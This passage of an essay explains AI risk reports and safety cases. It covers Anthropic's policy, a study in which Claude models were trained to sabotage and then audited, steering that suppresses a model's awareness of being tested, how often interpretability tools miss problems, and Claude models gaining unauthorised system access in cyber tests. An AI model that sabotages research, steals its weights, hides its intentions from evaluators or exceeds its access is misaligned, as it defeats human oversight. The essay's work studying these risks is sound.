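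However, none of the pillars was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models could already do "quite scary things", so the argument from inability was doubtful. The argument about intentions nearly worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in the context makes a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for the last pillar. If the argument from inability fails and the other two each fail 10% of the time, both fail together 1% of the time if their failures are independent, and more often if they share a weakness.

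Bowman and colleagues instead described nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights. They collected a few dozen smaller claims and explained how the evidence fitted together for each pathway. The work took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

The exercise also revealed that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three of the pathways, and that an interpretability method Anthropic hadn't prioritised could have made part of the case much stronger. Bowman prefers the term "risk report" because "safety case" suggests the rigour of fields with decades of failure statistics.

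Anthropic has since changed the policy behind these reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next risk level. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of certain powerful systems make a "strong argument" that those systems won't make a global catastrophe much more likely by committing sabotage. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the industry recommendations unilaterally.

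Under the policy, once models can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic plans to carry out assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and to test its auditing methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them. The word "meaningfully" leaves open how much of the conclusion should depend on a model's internals. The policy also recommends that developers of such models carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, which would include interpretability results.

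Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment that shows up across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four narrower arguments, based on:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training these models received
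- the alignment assessment of the models

Anthropic concludes from each argument only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". It combines them to conclude "very unlikely", which depends on the arguments having at least partly different weaknesses. Interpretability is used mainly in the alignment assessment, so it is one source of support among several. But a mistake in training could both make a model misaligned and make the tools used to assess it unreliable, which would undermine two of the four arguments at once.

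The 2024 sketch treated guarding against this danger as a precaution, but Anthropic now makes claims about it that the company has to defend. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the alignment assessment faces little significant risk from contamination or Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview spends about three pages on the same risks.

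### Do internal tools help auditors?

An interpretability tool strengthens a safety case only if it adds something to ordinary tests of behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used such tests without an interpretability tool. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

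The auditor identified all five models correctly. The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts. The auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores, so this test didn't require looking inside the models.

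Treutlein and colleagues point out that their saboteurs acted openly, which made the task easier. They suggest that future tests use models that hide their intentions, sabotage their work more subtly or recognise when they are being tested. Internal tools would have more to add in those cases.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides an example involving a model that recognised tests. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recounts that the model showed no misalignment in its evaluations, but was also much better than earlier models at noticing that it was in one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference while the model was running:

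*h*′ = *h* − α(*h*_test − *h*_user),

where *h* is the model's current activations and α sets the strength of the change. This seemed to stop the model from thinking it was in a test, so the researchers could use their evaluations again.

The researchers used the model's internals to change the conditions of the test, but still judged the model by its behaviour. People can read what the altered model did if it misbehaves, but when it behaves well, they still need to know whether the change removed its suspicion that it was being tested or only made that suspicion harder to see.

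Nanda's team found that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of. Simpler tools such as probes worked better for detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. This suggests that a developer following Anthropic's sketch should use SAEs to discover what to monitor, and probes to do much of the monitoring.

### Finding problems and certifying their absence

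Auditors who use a tool to find problems don't have to trust it much. If a feature suggests that a model has a hidden goal, they can look for behaviour that confirms it. Once they have confirmed the problem, the tool's reliability no longer matters. A false alarm mainly wastes their time.

A developer who uses the tool to certify that there are no problems has nothing to confirm in this way. The value of a clean reading depends on how often the tool misses a problem, and small changes in that rate matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a saboteur, and a clean reading has to reduce this to 0.1%. If honest models always pass, the tool can miss no more than about 0.9% of saboteurs. Now suppose optimisation pressure makes the tool miss ten times as many:

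| | Before the pressure | After the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs the tool misses | 0.9% | 9% |
| Saboteurs it finds out of every 1,000 | 991 | 910 |
| Chance that a model with a clean reading is a saboteur | 0.1% | 1% |

The tool is still very good at finding saboteurs and catches only about 8% fewer than before, but a clean reading now leaves ten times as much risk. The developer might not notice the change, because a model that has become safer would also produce fewer alarms. Even the original miss rate would be hard to prove, since doing so with 95% confidence would take about 330 test saboteurs without a miss.

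A search can find real problems and still be poor evidence that there are no others, even without any pressure to evade it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August it found a fourth incident in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. The first three findings were still correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that there were no other incidents.

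Finding no sign of a problem is still some evidence of safety if a problem would probably have been visible. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* interprets Anthropic's August report to mean that the company treats the lack of evidence for a kind of misalignment as a sign that the risk is low, because it thinks its models are unlikely to misbehave in secret. This inference is reasonable only while the models are poor at concealment. Anthropic acknowledges that they might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise evaluations more often, than it believes.

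Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial understanding among the main risks of using interpretability for safety. A developer could limit this risk by regularly measuring how often its interpretability tool misses known problems. After each major round of training, the developer could make copies of the new model, train each copy to misbehave in a different way, and check how many the tool detects. A rising miss rate would show that the tool had become less reliable. A steady rate would be weaker evidence that the tool was still reliable, because the training that made the copies misbehave might also have made them easier to detect.
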